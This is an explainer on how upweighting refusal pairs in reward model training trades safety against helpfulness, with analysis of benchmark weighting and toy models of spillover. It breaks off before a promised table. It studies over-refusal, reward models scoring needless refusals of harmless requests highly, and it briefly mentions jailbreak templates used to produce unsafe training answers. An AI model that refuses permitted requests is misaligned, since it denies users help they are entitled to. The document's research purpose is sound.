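# Safety versus helpfulness trade-offs when upweighting refusal data in reward model training

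## Reward models, refusal pairs and data mixtures

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which should be higher for answers that people would prefer. Developers use this number to train or steer the policy, the language model that answers users. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers fit the reward model to preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Some of the prompts are requests that an assistant should refuse, and every team has to decide how many of these to include and how much weight to give them.

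Suppose a team trains a reward model on a mixture of 80,000 preference pairs combined from all its sources. Of these, 4,000 are refusal pairs, in which the prompt is harmful, the refusal is the chosen answer and the compliant answer is the rejected one. The team adds another 4,000 refusal pairs, retrains the model and tests it on RewardBench, a public test set for reward models that Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. The safety score rises from 86 to 91, but the score on Chat Hard, a category of tricky chat comparisons, falls from 76 to 73, and accuracy on harmless requests that sound dangerous falls from 93 to 87. The team must decide whether the safety gain justifies these losses.

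The numbers here are invented, but *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case in which adding one batch of safety pairs reduced a reward model's general preference accuracy by more than it improved safety. The best choice for the team in the example depends on how the extra pairs changed the reward model's scores and how those changes will affect a policy trained on them.

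### From pairs to scores

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small one that outputs a single number. Write r(x, y) for the number it gives to answer y on prompt x. Training rests on a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each option has a hidden strength p, and a judge prefers option i to option j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Setting each strength to e^r gives the form that reward models use:

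$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. The reward margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. At a margin of 0, the model gives the chosen answer a 50% chance of being preferred. At a margin of 2 the chance is 88%, or odds of about 7.4 to 1, and at −1 it is 27%. Only differences between scores matter, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 3.2 has no meaning on its own.

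The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, a margin of 0 gives 0.69 and a margin of −1 gives 1.31. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over the mixture, so pairs the model ranks wrongly affect it most, and pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect.

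The loss on a comparison keeps falling as the margin between its two answers grows, so training never quite stops widening that margin. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, worked out how this affects rare comparisons. Suppose there are three answers, and the first is truly better than the other two by one point. The data compare the first with the second a thousand times and the first with the third only once. That single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring the wrong answer, and whichever answer it favours, the loss is lowest when the margin between the two is infinite. A kind of harmful request that appears only once or twice in a mixture is in much the same position as the third answer.

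(Some newer reward models don't use this loss. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a large language model to reason in text about two answers, then give each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 to 6. It still learns from compared answers, so the question of which pairs to include carries over.)

### What the policy does with a score

In reinforcement learning the policy writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty, based on a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for drifting away from the policy they started with. If the optimisation were perfect, it would end at a policy for which Zhu and colleagues give the formula:

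$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y')}}$$

The starting policy is π₀, and λ is large when the penalty is weak. If we group the possible answers into refusals and compliant answers, give each group a single score, and divide one group's probability by the other's, the denominator cancels. The new odds of refusing equal the old odds multiplied by e^(λ × margin), where the margin is the refusal score minus the compliant score. If the starting policy refuses a harmless request 5% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores the refusal one point above the compliant answer, the refusal rate rises to about 12.5% with λ at 1 and to 51% with λ at 3. Real training runs stop short of this ideal, but the formula shows that the refusal rate depends jointly on the sign and size of the margin, the strength of the penalty, and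 how often the policy refused to begin with.

In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without training the policy. Suppose the same policy refuses 5% of the time. If the reward model ranks refusals highest, best-of-16 returns a refusal 56% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the sixteen answers is a refusal. If the reward model ranks refusals lowest, best-of-16 almost never returns one. A larger N gives more chances of finding a good answer, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) warns that it also gives more chances of finding one that exploits the reward model's mistakes.

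### Refusal pairs and contrast pairs

In a mild example of a refusal pair, a user asks for an anonymous letter that will scare a neighbour into moving out. The chosen answer is a refusal, and the rejected answer is the letter. In a contrast pair, the prompt is harmless, so the compliant answer is chosen and the refusal is rejected. For example, if a user asks how to kill a frozen process on a laptop, the chosen answer gives the command and the rejected answer is a refusal to help with killing.

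The prompt in a contrast pair need not sound dangerous. Liu and colleagues give the example "How to make a cake?" But harmless prompts that sound alarming may make better training data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) takes the phrases that set off refusals in a harmful training set and builds harmless prompts around them. Fine-tuning with 248 such examples gave a much better balance of safety and willingness to answer than fine-tuning with some 22,000 generic instructions, which left strong over-refusal. Those experiments fine-tuned policies directly, without a reward model, but the finding seems likely to transfer, since a reward model trained only on harmless prompts like the cake question can separate them from harmful ones by vocabulary.

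"Safety data" can mean examples that teach a model to refuse harmful prompts, examples that teach it not to refuse safe ones, or both. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), the safe portion of the training set contains only toxic prompts with refusals. This is fine-tuning data, with one answer per prompt. NVIDIA's safety preference data for *Nemotron 3 Nano* contain both kinds of example. For harmful prompts, the rejected answers are unsafe outputs, some of which the team got by wrapping the prompt in a jailbreak template, which is text designed to get round a model's safety training. For safe prompts, the rejected answers are refusals that the team deliberately generated with refusal templates. The team used five open models to generate candidate answers, filtered them, and drew one pair per prompt at random from those that remained.

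Doubling the safety data can therefore mean two quite different interventions. Doubling a refusal-only set gives the reward model twice as many examples in which refusing is the preferred response, but no new examples in which another response is preferred. Doubling a set like NVIDIA's also doubles the examples that mark needless refusals as worse, so the reward model could end up favoring refusal either more or less on a borderline harmless prompt.

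### Three ways of upweighting

A team can upweight refusal pairs by adding new ones, repeating existing ones, or scaling up their loss. In the mixture of 80,000 pairs, doubling their weight by any of these methods raises their share of the total from 5% to 9.5% (8,000 out of 84,000). More generally, if refusal pairs have a share p of the total weight, multiplying their weight by w changes that share to wp / (1 − p + wp).

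An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, compare sampling a group more often with multiplying its loss. The two methods give the same expected training step. Adding new pairs also gives this step, but only at the start of training and only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Once the model has fitted a pair, it learns little from a copy but still learns from a new pair.

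In practice, training uses small random batches, and the two methods produce different noise. Multiplying the loss produces occasional large steps, while repeating examples produces frequent small ones. An and colleagues built a toy problem in which one group should have had 60% of the weight but supplied only 10% of the samples. Multiplying that group's loss moved the model away from the correct solution within a few steps, even when it started very close, while resampling kept it there. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, found a milder effect in machine translation. Repeating the scarce language gave steadier gradients and faster learning but also earlier overfitting, and with enough training both methods reached the same validation loss. Neither experiment used reward models. For modest factors the noise probably matters little, since a batch of 128 pairs from the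 team's original mixture would already contain about six refusal pairs.

Overfitting is a more serious worry, and here the evidence does come from reward models. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers had people rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave up to 36 comparisons. When they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass because the same answers kept recurring. Putting all the comparisons from a prompt into one batch fixed the problem. A team that repeats its 4,000 refusal pairs five times risks the same overfitting, and the model may memorise the stock wording of the refusals.

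In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image and text classifiers with the loss on one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights affected predictions early in training, but the effect faded until models with very different weights gave similar predictions. Removing examples of a class had a lasting effect. Their explanation is that once a network can classify every training example correctly, it no longer has to trade errors on one class against errors on the other, so the weights stop mattering. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading. This should be less of a concern for reward models, which are usually trained for a single pass over the data, since Byrd and Lipton's text classifier needed more than 100 passes before the effect of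 the most extreme weights wore off. Still, the result suggests that the choice of prompts in a mixture matters more in the long run than their weights.

That favours adding new pairs over copying existing ones, but new pairs also change the topics, lengths and refusal styles in the data. Researchers who add a whole safety dataset therefore cannot tell whether these changes or the extra weight on refusals moved the scores.

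Upweighting refusal pairs by any method reduces the other data's share of the training weight. If the team holds training at 80,000 pairs, doubling the refusal pairs from 4,000 to 8,000 means dropping 4,000 others. If it trains for longer instead, it keeps all the other pairs, but their share of the weight falls from 95% to 90.5%. A lower Chat Hard score might then reflect something the model learned from the refusal pairs, or only the smaller share of chat comparisons.

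### Over-refusal and under-refusal

Over-refusal is a policy's refusal of requests it should answer, and under-refusal is its compliance with requests it should refuse. A reward model only scores responses, but it can make a ranking error by scoring a refusal above a good answer to a harmless prompt. This error can reach the policy only if the policy produces refusals on such prompts, and other reward signals may counteract it. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), for example, sets the reward on harmless prompts to the average of a Skywork reward model's score and a verdict from GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model used there to discourage refusals. If the reward model favored refusals, its score would have to outweigh that verdict to push the policy toward over-refusal.

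Measuring either rate means sampling answers from a policy and using judgement to sort them. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts, and counts refusals of the safe prompts as over-refusal. It labels refusal and harm separately, since an answer that doesn't refuse may still not comply (it may just ramble). The competing-rewards paper grades refusals from 1 to 5, where a 2 covers hedged or partial help, including an answer that declines the exact request but offers a useful safe alternative. Counting a 2 as a refusal could change a policy's over-refusal rate a good deal. A preference pair that contains only a flat refusal and full compliance leaves out these in-between answers, which are also becoming a deliberate aim of training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025)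 describes how OpenAI gave o3 refusal training but used "safe-completion" training, which concentrates on whether the output is safe, for GPT-5 Thinking.

Refusal rates can also change with model size, even when the training data stay the same. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose safety behaviour was trained by reinforcement learning on a mix of harmful and harmless requests. In early runs, the developers increased the model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or the recipe. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, but the pass rate on harmful requests also fell by 3.1%. The larger policy learned a different boundary from the same safety training, and scores computed on a reward model alone would not have detected the change.

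## What the Safety and Chat Hard scores measure

RewardBench tests a reward model without involving a policy. Each item is a prompt with two answers that people or other language models wrote in advance, and Lambert and colleagues checked by hand that one is better. The reward model scores each answer separately and gets the item right if the better answer scores higher, so guessing averages 50%.

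Accuracy depends only on whether the reward model scores the better answer higher, so a correct ranking with a margin of 0.01 counts the same as one with a margin of 5. In idealized reinforcement learning with λ = 1, the smaller margin multiplies the odds of the better answer by 1.01 and the larger one by 148. A reward model's effect on a policy can therefore change considerably while its accuracy stays the same.

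The benchmark has five categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety, Reasoning, and Prior Sets, which collects older preference test sets. Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, every item has equal weight, so larger subsets count for more. The overall score averages the five categories with Prior Sets at half weight, so a one-point change in Safety or Chat Hard changes the overall score by 0.22 points. If the other categories stayed the same, the team whose extra refusal pairs raised Safety by 5 points and cut Chat Hard by 3 would see its overall score rise by 0.44 points, and its new model would look like an improvement on a leaderboard.

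### The Safety subsets

| Subset | Items | Better answer | Where the answers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals Dangerous | 100 | Refusal | Refusals from GPT-3.5, harmful text from an uncensored model |
| Refusals Offensive | 100 | Refusal | The same |
| XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | Full or partial refusal | Several chat models, with some compliant answers written by hand |
| Do-Not-Answer | 136 | Harmless answer | Several chat models |
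| XSTest Should Respond | 250 | Compliant answer | Several chat models, with a stock refusal where none refused |

The top four rows supply 490 should-refuse items, and the last row supplies all 250 should-respond items.

The team used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write the prompts for the dangerous and offensive subsets from human-written seeds. It took the refusals from GPT-3.5 because it found them more varied and detailed than GPT-4's. The harmful answers come from Dolphin, a version of the open model Mistral 7B trained to remove its restrictions.

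The team kept XSTest's original safe and unsafe labels, which count a question about violence in a fictional story as safe. It collected answers from several chat models, some of them under a cautious system prompt, and picked one refusal and one compliant answer for each prompt. No model complied with 46 of the 200 unsafe prompts, and the team couldn't feasibly get people to write the toxic answers, so it dropped those prompts. They probably included a larger share of the most blatant requests, which would make the remaining 154 somewhat subtler than the full 200.

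No model refused some of the safe prompts, so the team used a fixed sentence as the rejected answer: "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." A reward model can get these items right by giving low scores to very short answers, or to that particular sentence, without detecting that the prompt is harmless. The refusals in the dangerous and offensive subsets are GPT-3.5's more detailed ones. A reward model that scored long refusals high and curt ones low could therefore do well on both kinds of item and appear to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

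Do-Not-Answer is a set of about 900 questions that a responsible model shouldn't answer. RewardBench uses 136 of them. The better answer is a harmless one, which may be gentler than a flat refusal. Reward models that do well on other subsets often do poorly on this one. Starling-RM-34B, for example, scores 97% on the offensive prompts and 62% on Do-Not-Answer.

### Refusals count for twice as much as compliance

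Write *a* for a reward model's accuracy on the 490 should-refuse items and *b* for its accuracy on the 250 should-respond items. The Safety score is then

$$S = \frac{490\,a + 250\,b}{740} \approx 0.662\,a + 0.338\,b$$

A reward model that always scores the refusal higher has *a* at 100% and *b* at 0%, and gets 66%. One that always scores the compliant answer higher gets 34%. Both figures count every harmless answer in Do-Not-Answer as a refusal. Random guessing would get 50%, so a model can score well above or below chance while ignoring the prompt.

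The same weights apply to changes in accuracy. If extra refusal pairs raise should-refuse accuracy by 10 points and lower should-respond accuracy by 15, the Safety score still rises by about 1.6 points (0.662 × 10 − 0.338 × 15). The score starts to fall only when the loss in should-respond accuracy is nearly twice the gain in should-refuse accuracy.

In the invented example from the start, Safety rose from 86 to 91 while accuracy on harmless requests fell from 93 to 87. If that accuracy comes from the XSTest should-respond items, the formula implies that should-refuse accuracy rose from about 82 to 93. The new model gets 52 more harmful requests right and 15 more harmless ones wrong. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how often users make each kind of request, and for a general assistant, harmless requests surely make up far more than the one in three they do in RewardBench.

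The imbalance may be even larger, because the Safety averages that Lambert and colleagues report don't match their stated subset sizes. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B-Chat has a reported average of 76.3, but its subset scores and the stated sizes give 71.2. Swapping the sizes of the two XSTest subsets, so that should-refuse has 250 items and should-respond has 154, gives exactly 76.3. The same swap reproduces the averages of all eight models in the paper's main safety comparison, so the sizes were most likely swapped somewhere in the scoring. With the swapped sizes, a model that always favours refusal gets 79%, and the trade of 10 points gained for 15 lost raises the score by 4.8 points instead of 1.6. The subset scores are therefore more reliable than the average for comparing two reward models on safety.

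### Chat Hard

Chat Hard has 456 items from two sources. MT-Bench, a set of chat questions on which GPT-4 graded models' answers, supplies 37 pairs in which one answer scored 7 or 8 and the other 5 or 6. The remaining 419 come from LLMBar, a collection made to test language models that act as judges. One hundred of these are ordinary comparisons (LLMBar Natural). The other 319, or 70% of the whole category, are adversarial. Their makers chose or wrote the worse answer so that it would fool a judge:

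- Neighbor (134 items) uses an answer to a closely related prompt from the same dataset.
- GPTInst (92) uses an answer to a similar prompt that GPT-4 made up.
- GPTOut (47) uses GPT-4's output when asked to be unhelpful on the original prompt.
- Manual (46) consists of trick pairs built by hand.

In an invented item in the Neighbor style, the prompt asks why bread dough needs time to rise. The better answer is two plain sentences about yeast giving off gas. The worse answer is a fluent, accurate and well-organised explanation of why cake batter rises in the oven, with a paragraph on baking powder, but it answers a different question. A reward model that scores general quality without checking the answer against the prompt will get this item and most others like it wrong, so its accuracy can fall far below 50%. Starling-RM-34B gets 91% on LLMBar Natural and 31% on Neighbor.

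Refusals play almost no part in the Chat Hard score. Lambert and colleagues ruled out refusals as the better answer in any category that tests capabilities, in their instructions for checking the data. They even removed a chat item in which a user wanted a doctor's view of severe stomach pain, because the chosen answer began by explaining that it came from an AI without a medical licence, which they judged too close to a refusal. So if upweighting taught a reward model to add a bonus to everything that reads like a refusal, the model would lose Chat Hard items only where the worse answer reads like one. The obvious candidates are the 47 GPTOut items, a tenth of the category. A large drop in Chat Hard would need another cause, such as less training on chat comparisons or a shift in which styles of answer score well.

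A model can also score well on Chat Hard without being good at judging answers. The very small Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat gets 62.9% on Chat Hard, ahead of Starling-RM-34B at 57.2%. But on the easiest chat subset, which pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from the much weaker Alpaca 7B, it ranks only 9% of the pairs correctly. It seems to score the less polished answer higher almost regardless of content, which raises its accuracy on adversarial items, where the polished answer is usually the wrong one. A change in Chat Hard is therefore hard to interpret without the ordinary Chat score.

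The category is also small enough for chance to matter. The example team's 3-point loss is a net loss of about 14 items. If only those 14 results changed, the loss is almost certainly real. But retraining usually changes results in both directions. If 40 items went from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. In the MT-Bench subset, a single item changes the score by 2.7 points.

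### Three groups of published reward models

Lambert and colleagues sort a sample of published models into three groups by their safety results. Some handle both kinds of request well, some favour refusal on nearly everything, and some favour compliance on nearly everything. The last column below recomputes the Safety average from the stated subset sizes.

| Model | Dangerous | Offensive | XSTest refuse | Do-Not-Answer | XSTest respond | Safety, printed | Safety, recomputed |
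|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Good at both* | | | | | | | |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 79.4 | 87.2 | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 84.0 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 61.8 | 93.6 | 88.2 | 87.7 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 82.0 | 89.0 | 85.7 | 70.6 | 90.4 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
| *Lean to refusal* | | | | | | | |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 93.0 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 78.7 | 56.8 | 82.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 90.4 | 41.6 | 76.3 | 71.2 |
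| *Lean to compliance* | | | | | | | |
| Ziya-LLaMA-7B | 39.0 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 33.8 | 90.4 | 60.2 | 64.0 |
| UltraRM-13B | 18.0 | 21.0 | 66.2 | 37.5 | 94.8 | 54.3 | 58.0 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 25.0 | 61.0 | 51.3 | 25.7 | 92.4 | 52.9 | 58.2 |

(The paper's appendix gives somewhat different figures for UltraRM, with 30 and 28 on the dangerous and offensive subsets, but the pattern is the same.)

StableLM and Tulu-2 are only 1.3 points apart on the printed average, but StableLM gets 43% of the harmless requests wrong and Tulu-2 about 10%. Another model, beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, has a printed Safety average of 81.8. It scores at least 99% on the dangerous, offensive and XSTest should-refuse subsets, but 35% on the should-respond items. The related model beaver-7b-v1.0-reward scores 3% on the dangerous prompts and 79% on the should-respond items.

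ArmoRM and Starling do well on both kinds of request, so a reward model can have high should-refuse accuracy without doing badly on harmless requests. The models that lean toward refusal don't do badly on Chat Hard either. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat gets 70.2% there, second only to ArmoRM in the table, while UltraRM gets 55.5% and Zephyr-7B-Gemma 49.6%.

These comparisons can't tell us what refusal data does, because the models differ in almost everything at once. They start from different base models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and they learned from different preference data, of which refusals are only one part. They also differ in training method. ArmoRM and UltraRM output a score directly. The Qwen, StableLM, Tulu-2 and Zephyr models are chat models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. To evaluate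 them, the team calculates an implied reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the model it started from, β is a constant, and the last term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The reward measures how much training raised the probability of an answer, not how probable the answer is now. For example, training might double the probability of a compliant answer, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, and raise that of a refusal tenfold, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. The refusal then gets the higher reward, although the model is still 200 times as likely to write the compliant answer. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat's score of 41.6% on should-respond items therefore does not mean that it refuses 58% of harmless requests when people use it.

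The formula also needs the right starting model. When Lambert and colleagues tried a similar but wrong one, accuracy dropped to about the level of guessing. The Qwen developers say only that they used DPO, so a mismatched starting model could explain some of the odd pattern in the Qwen results.

One pair of published models comes much closer to an experiment. According to Lambert and colleagues, Zephyr-7B-alpha and Zephyr-7B-beta differ only in how their developers filtered one preference dataset, and they attribute the gap in safety scores to the removal of refusals. Alpha scores 66% on the should-refuse items taken together, and beta scores 49%. On should-respond items, alpha scores 96.8% and beta 97.6%, and on Chat Hard they score 62.5% and 62.7%. Alpha is therefore 17 points better on harmful requests and less than one point worse on the other two measures. This is a single pair of DPO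 models, and alpha was still far from good at refusing, so it may have had room for an easy gain that a stronger model wouldn't have. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that Chat Hard scores must fall whenever refusals gain weight.

### RM-Bench scores the two kinds of request separately

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) reports should-respond and should-refuse accuracy separately. Its Safety score is the average of the two, regardless of how many items each has, so a reward model that always favours refusal gets 50%, the same as guessing. The trade of 10 points gained for 15 lost raises RewardBench's Safety score but lowers this one by 2.5 points.

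The 157 should-respond prompts come from XSTest. GPT-4o wrote both the better and the worse answers, but for the worse ones it had a system prompt instructing it to refuse whenever it was in doubt. In one item, the user asks how to bomb an enemy base in the video game Battlefield 3. The better answer lists air strikes and artillery, while the worse one is an apology that, in its longest version, adds tips on teamwork and respect for other players. The 284 should-refuse prompts come from XSTest, Do-Not-Answer and the source collection for RewardBench's dangerous and offensive subsets. GPT-4o wrote the refusals, and an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 wrote the harmful answers.

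Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The benchmark compares every version of the better answer with every version of the worse one. "Easy" accuracy is measured on pairs where the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted, "normal" accuracy on pairs where the styles match, and "hard" accuracy on pairs where the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted.

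RM-Bench separates a preference for refusals from a preference for length and formatting, which RewardBench mixes together. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, a reward model that gets 89% on RewardBench's should-respond items, gets 97% on RM-Bench's easy should-respond comparisons and 93% on the normal ones. On the hard ones, where the refusal is longer or better formatted than the helpful answer, it gets 58%. The model evidently has no general preference for refusing, but it still quite often scores an elaborate refusal above a helpful answer. RewardBench's stock refusal is a single sentence, so items that use it resemble RM-Bench's easy comparisons and would mostly miss this weakness. The weakness could matter for a team that adds refusal pairs with long, carefully formatted refusals, since the reward model may learn to reward the style along with the refusal.

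StableLM-2-12B-Chat, one of the models that lean to refusal on RewardBench, leans the same way here, with about 92% on should-refuse items and 38.5% on should-respond items. (The paper prints 85.86 for its should-refuse average, but the three style scores average 91.86, and only that figure fits the model's overall Safety score.)

RM-Bench also includes models that allow a fairer comparison of training data than RewardBench's three groups do. They all start from the same 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model, and each was trained on 60,000 pairs from a single source. Each source has one standard reward model, which outputs a score, and one DPO model.

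| Source of the 60,000 pairs | Reward model, should respond | Reward model, should refuse | DPO model, should respond | DPO model, should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 65.5 | 89.0 | 58.5 | 94.5 |
| Nectar | 61.6 | 84.6 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| StackExchange | 81.1 | 50.1 | 66.3 | 71.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 66.0 | 47.3 | 90.0 | 34.5 |

HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements about which answer is more helpful or less harmful, gives the highest should-refuse accuracy for both reward models and DPO models. The reward model trained on StackExchange, where people vote on answers to technical and general questions, is no better than chance on harmful requests but the best of the four reward models on harmless ones. This looks like the expected trade-off. Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two chatbots' answers, fits the pattern less well. Its reward model is poor on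 both kinds of request, while its DPO model is excellent on harmless requests and very bad on harmful ones. Switching the training method on the same data source moved should-respond accuracy by 24 points. The four sources also differ in topics, answer length and labelling, so comparing them shows the effect of a whole dataset rather than of its refusals alone.

### RewardBench 2 has no separate penalty for refusing harmless requests

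*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the pairs with sets of four answers, one right and three wrong, in every category except one, which tests questions with several correct answers. The reward model has to score the right answer above all three others, so guessing earns 25%. A reward model that gets 90% of individual comparisons right would score about 73% on sets of four if its mistakes were independent.

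The new Safety category has 450 items with prompts from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should decline a user's request. Malik and colleagues adapted CoCoNot's categories and rubrics, and GPT-4o used the rubrics to judge whether each answer complied. They also kept the items conservative in areas where users might disagree about what a model should do. They describe each item as combining one answer that correctly declines with three that comply.

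If every item follows that design, a reward model that always favours refusal gets 100%, and one that always favours compliance gets 0%. Complying is never correct in items built this way, although Malik and colleagues say that the category tests whether reward models correctly comply or refuse. A sharp fall in should-respond accuracy lowers the Safety score on the original benchmark, but it would not change the score here. A team that upweights refusal pairs and watches only this category will therefore see the improvement in refusals but not the loss of accuracy on harmless requests.

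Focus, the successor to Chat Hard, has 495 items. It adapts LLMBar's method. A language model rewrites a real user's prompt to ask for something slightly different, and the answer to the rewritten prompt misses the original request. Each item compares one natural answer to the original prompt with three of these off-topic answers. The team checked the method by hand but did not check every item. Focus therefore tests much the same skill as the adversarial part of Chat Hard, mostly without the near-ties between two reasonable answers. Most of the benchmark's prompts, including those in Focus, come from real conversations that earlier test sets had not used, so a reward model is less likely to have already trained on them.

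### How much room is left

In the 2024 RewardBench paper, the best Safety score was 92.2, from ArmoRM, and the best Chat Hard score was 80.6, from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro acting as a judge. Reward models then improved quickly. Malik and colleagues report that the leaders on the original benchmark score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, where the best averages in June 2025 were about 75 to 77. This implies that those leaders score roughly 95 on the original, so a change in training data has little room to raise their scores.

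Models have more room to improve on the new benchmark's average, but not in Safety and Focus, the two categories relevant here. In June 2025, the second version of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the top Safety score, 96.9, and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B had the top Focus score, 97.6. Models had the most difficulty with following precise instructions, where none scored above 56%, and with mathematics and factual accuracy.

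RM-Bench shows the same thing on harmful requests. The top model in October 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, got 98.3% on should-refuse items and 93.1% on should-respond items. Extra refusal pairs could have raised its should-refuse accuracy by at most 1.7 points but could have lowered its accuracy on harmless requests by much more.

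## How weighted refusal pairs change scores and refusal rates, in theory

Training on refusal pairs about harmful requests can change a reward model's scores on harmless requests, because the model scores both with the same parameters. A toy reward with three parameters shows how. Its numbers are made up for illustration.

$$r = a\,R + b\,R\,h + c\,q$$

*R* is 1 if the answer is a refusal and 0 if it complies, *h* is the reward model's estimate of the prompt's harmfulness (from 0 to 1), and *q* is its estimate of the answer's quality. Training sets *a*, *b* and *c*. A higher *a* raises the scores of all refusals, a higher *b* raises them further by an amount that grows with *h*, and *c* is the weight on quality.

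The formula has no term for the prompt's harmfulness alone, because such a term would add the same amount to the scores of both answers in a pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Recognising a harmful prompt therefore matters only if it changes how a refusal scores relative to the other answers.

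For two answers of equal quality, the refusal margin (the refusal's score minus the compliant answer's) is a + bh. In a good reward model, this margin is positive on harmful prompts and negative on harmless ones. For example, if a = −3 and b = 5, the margin is +1.5 at h = 0.9 and −1 for a harmless request that sounds somewhat dangerous (h = 0.4).

### Spillover onto harmless prompts

Ignoring the size of the loss for now, one unit gradient step on a refusal pair at h = 0.9 moves each parameter by its effect on the margin, so *a* rises by 1 and *b* by 0.9. The refusal margin on a prompt with harm h therefore rises by 1 + 0.9h. The increase is 1.81 on the harmful prompt, 1.36 on the borderline one at h = 0.4, and 1 on a request for a cake recipe at h = 0. The borderline prompt's margin rises three quarters as much as the harmful prompt's, although the step used no data about the borderline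 prompt.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* derives a similar relation for language models, in which fine-tuning on one prompt changes the probability of refusing another roughly in proportion to the similarity of their gradients. In the paper's measurements, this similarity was high between toxic prompts and prompts that only sound toxic throughout safety fine-tuning. In one small model, the probability of refusing an ordinary question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% partway through.

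*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* shows that the spillover weakens as harmless prompts become less similar to the harmful training prompts. The researchers removed the harmful part from training prompts and rephrased the rest into versions progressively less like the original. After fine-tuning with 80% of the loss weight on harmless examples, the model refused 71% of the most similar harmless versions and 45% of the least similar, up from 4% and 2% before fine-tuning. The experiments in both papers trained policies directly, so they support the mechanism but don't show how large its effect is in a reward model.

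Adding a contrast pair at h = 0.4 with the same weight lowers *a* by 1 and *b* by 0.4, which cuts the net change to 0.45 on the harmful prompt and 0.20 on the borderline one. Giving the contrast pair about 1.17 times the refusal pair's weight brings the borderline change to zero, but leaves only 0.22 of the original 1.81 on the harmful prompt. This arithmetic overstates how much of the refusal pair's benefit is lost by protecting harmless requests, because it assumes that every pair has an equally strong effect per unit of weight.

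### Pairs that are wrong pull hardest

Real training scales each step by the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss. Let m be the margin of the chosen answer over the rejected one. The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so

$$\frac{d}{dm}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big] = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big) = -\sigma(-m)$$

A pair that the model already ranks correctly by 2 points has its gradient multiplied by a factor of 0.12. For a pair it ranks wrongly by 2 points, the factor is 0.88, so that pair gets about seven times the weight. Direct preference optimisation has a similar factor, and when Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without it, the language model could degenerate.

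Suppose the toy reward model starts out favouring refusals by 2 points on every prompt (a = 2, b = 0) and then trains on the refusal pair and the contrast pair together, with a step size of 1. The table shows the refusal margins during training, first with equal weights and then with the refusal pair's weight doubled.

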